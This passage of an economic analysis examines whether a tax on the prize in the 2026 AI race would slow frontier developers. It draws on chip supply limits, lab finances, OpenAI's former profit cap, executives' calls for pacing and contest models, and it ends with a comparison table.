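The basic models let a firm buy as much research as it wants at a constant price, which AI developers could not do in 2026. Akimitsu finds that their suppliers are far more concentrated than the developers themselves. TSMC does about 90 percent of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, and ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A new power plant in the United States typically waits about five years for a grid connection. Matsuoka adds that contract prices for ordinary memory chips rose by about 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026, with little new factory capacity due before 2027.

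When the supply of chips is fixed, a prize tax may lower their price without slowing research. Suppose three developers compete in a raffle for a prize of $900 billion, and chips are their only expense. They spend $600 billion in total, so if 20 million chips are available, each sells for $30,000. A 50 percent gross tax halves what the developers are willing to spend, and the price falls to $15,000. They still buy all 20 million chips and work as fast as before, while the suppliers bear the loss. This holds only if nobody else wants the chips at the lower price, and only until suppliers can adjust, since lower prices would discourage them from building new factories.

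If the suppliers instead keep their prices fixed and ration their customers, a moderate tax may not affect spending. In the two-firm raffle for 100 million, each firm would like to spend 25 million. If each can get only 15 million worth of chips, a gross tax of up to 40 percent leaves their spending unchanged, because both firms still want to spend at least 15 million.

Money is scarcer for some developers than for others. 虎嗅网 reports that Google's parent, Alphabet, spent $51.4 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, and that its free cash flow was negative for the second quarter in a row, at minus $9.1 billion. Its share price fell by more than 10 percent at one point after the announcement. A tax on Alphabet's current profits could therefore restrain its spending in a way that the basic models miss. Only part of Alphabet's capital investment goes toward the AI race,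 though, because its data centers also serve Google's cloud customers and other products.

Anthropic, by contrast, had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the documents for the company's planned share sale. It also had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. But its commitments to buy computing power came to about $800 billion, six times its cash, so it will need either very large revenues or more money from investors.

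The expected prize matters most when investors decide whether to finance such commitments. They will do so only if they expect a large reward, and a credible future tax would make them less willing. Contracts already signed would limit the immediate effect, just as in Loury's model a tax imposed after firms have paid for their research cannot slow them down.

### Goals other than profit

A tax affects a developer only to the extent that the developer cares about taxable profit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that the company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Karpf, who is more skeptical, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief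 executive called for a slowdown. A leader could well profit from a rule that slows everyone and leaves the ranking unchanged.

Prestige and a sense of mission weaken the effect of a tax, just as the pleasure of winning does in laboratory contests. The tax would barely influence a government that backs a developer for military reasons.

When OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. For those investors, the cap once worked like a 100 percent tax on the part of any prize above that limit.

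Suppose $1 billion invested in OpenAI would grow to $50 billion if the company did well and to $400 billion if it won the race outright. With the cap limiting the payout to $100 billion, winning would be worth only twice as much as doing well, instead of eight times. In races where moving faster risks losing everything, this smaller gain from winning would be a good reason to be careful.

In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit received about 26 percent of the company. A fixed stake takes the same fraction of every outcome. In the example, the other investors would keep $37 billion if the company did well and $296 billion if it won, so winning would again be worth eight times as much. This resembles a move from a steeply progressive tax to a proportional one. The change may have mattered less in practice than this suggests, since the cap applied to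 investors and not directly to the managers who set the company's pace.

### Would they slow down if rivals did?

Several AI executives spoke favorably of a pause or slowdown in 2026. Asked in January whether he would favor a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" (Fudenberg and Koh). Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal. In June, Anthropic called for an option to slow or pause frontier development (Quartz 2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the U.S. government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By early September, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

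On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and within nine hours Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Hassabis had all endorsed it. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, also reports that David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

The labs have mostly not taken up that challenge. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) commits Anthropic to only one step on its own, which is to let outside evaluators work inside the company. It leaves limits on speed to a later step that requires the whole industry. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share-sale documents the same way. On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that it is voluntary and sets no limit on speed.

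Google released Argon and Carbon within seven weeks of Hassabis's endorsement. That is weak evidence against his sincerity, because both models were presumably well under way when he gave it. Altman did give something up when he said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. In November, Amodei proposed laws that would include a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and said that Anthropic had taken first steps toward following such rules voluntarily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that OpenAI wants to pace its work too.

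These statements fit more than one model. In Gan's race, all the labs would prefer to go slowly together, but each would gain by speeding up again once the others had slowed. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival slow down doesn't want to speed up. An executive in either situation would sincerely say that he would slow down if everyone did. The labs in Gan's race would need an enforced rule to slow down, while the firms in that version of Fudenberg and Koh's model might need only trust and good information about each other.

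Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, which would limit even an agreement among American companies. A tax that could not reach Chinese developers would have the same weakness, and it would make the race more even as long as the taxed companies were ahead.

### The case for a winner-take-all race

The strongest reason to expect one decisive prize is that AI has begun to help build its successors. Amodei writes that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of this. If the best AI also does the best research, the leader should pull further ahead with each generation. Anthropic's investors are reading a similar argument. According to Mowshowitz, the company's core plan is to have AI improve itself, and it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise.

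Faster progress would raise the value of a lead if a lab's odds against a rival equal the ratio of their capabilities raised to a power m, as in Tullock's formula. If capability grows at a rate g per month, a lead of d months multiplies the odds by e^(mgd), so Gan's k equals mg. If capability doubles every six months, his value of 0.075 implies that m is about 0.65. If the doubling time fell to one month and m stayed the same, k would rise to 0.45. A lab three months ahead of two equally capable rivals would then win 66 percent of the time instead of 38 percent.

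But faster growth does not by itself lengthen the lead. If the rivals follow the same path, they reach every level three months after the leader, however steep the path becomes. To win permanently, the leader has to use those three months to secure a lasting advantage, such as by signing up most of the customers, buying the scarce chips or finding a way to stop rivals from copying it. Growth may also stop accelerating. In an international review of AI safety published in February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow, continue at its recent rate or speed up dramatically.

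### The case for a lasting oligopoly

The market in 2026 looked more like an oligopoly, in which a few large companies each keep a profitable share. Several developers were within a few points of each other, none had as much as a fifth of usage on OpenRouter, and a company that had fallen behind recovered.

High costs could keep the number of frontier developers small. In the lower of Matsuoka's two forecasts, the cost of a leading training run rises twelvefold by 2030. If that happens and the prize does not grow, the free-entry formula for the raffle implies that the number of firms will fall by a factor of about 3.5. Newcomers also have to buy chips at 2026 prices, while established companies own older chips that they have largely paid for. Matsuoka estimates that this makes computing about three times as expensive for newcomers.

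Some companies also behave as if they do not expect a single winner. xAI leased an entire data center, with more than 200,000 AI chips, to Anthropic for about $1.25 billion a month. A company that expected the winner to take everything would be unlikely to rent such an important asset to a rival unless it had already given up. Matsuoka's description of xAI and Meta in July as former AI labs would fit that explanation, but by November Meta's newest model was third in Arena's ranking.

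Matsuoka gives a 25 percent chance to an oligopoly of companies that own older data centers, and the same chance to a crash in which AI becomes a cheap commodity. Such a crash would leave little prize to tax.

In an oligopoly, much of each developer's profit is uncontested, so taxing only the contested part could slow a dangerous race, if tax authorities could tell the two apart. In a winner-take-all race, nearly everything the developers could earn is contested. A tax on the prize would still reduce their spending on chips and staff, unless supply already limits that spending, but it would give them little reason to take fewer risks.

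The table compares each family of models with this evidence. The last column is for a gross tax on all rivals unless otherwise noted.

| Model family | What fits | What does not fit | Predicted effect of a prize tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races with a random discovery date | Spending buys speed, and nobody knows when breakthroughs will come | There is no single discovery, and past work helps later work | Slower progress, but little change while chips or power set the limit |
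| Lottery contests | Several developers share the market, and a small lead does not decide everything | The prize probably grows with spending, and knowledge spreads | Spending falls by at least the tax rate if developers care only about profit |
| All-pay auctions | Scores are close, and a slightly better model can take first place | Second and third place still earn money | Spending falls in proportion, but a tax on the leader alone can raise it |
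| Free-entry models | Training costs are high and rising | Chips and power also keep firms out, while copying is cheap | Fewer leading developers, though cheap imitators may remain |
| Multistage races with a finish | Developers pass visible milestones, and self-improving AI might create a finish line | Google returned from far behind, and in-house progress is hidden | Followers quit earlier, which is plausible only if a decisive lead is possible |
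| Step-by-step innovation | The lead changes repeatedly, and developers earn money along the way | There are more than two rivals, and followers can catch up in one jump | Slower progress, with the size of the effect depending on whether leaders or followers pay more |
| Races with a shared risk of disaster | Executives say that they would slow down if rivals did | Nobody has measured the risk, the contested share or the value of a lead | Almost no effect on risk-taking from a proportional tax, and less haste from a tax on the contested prize alone |
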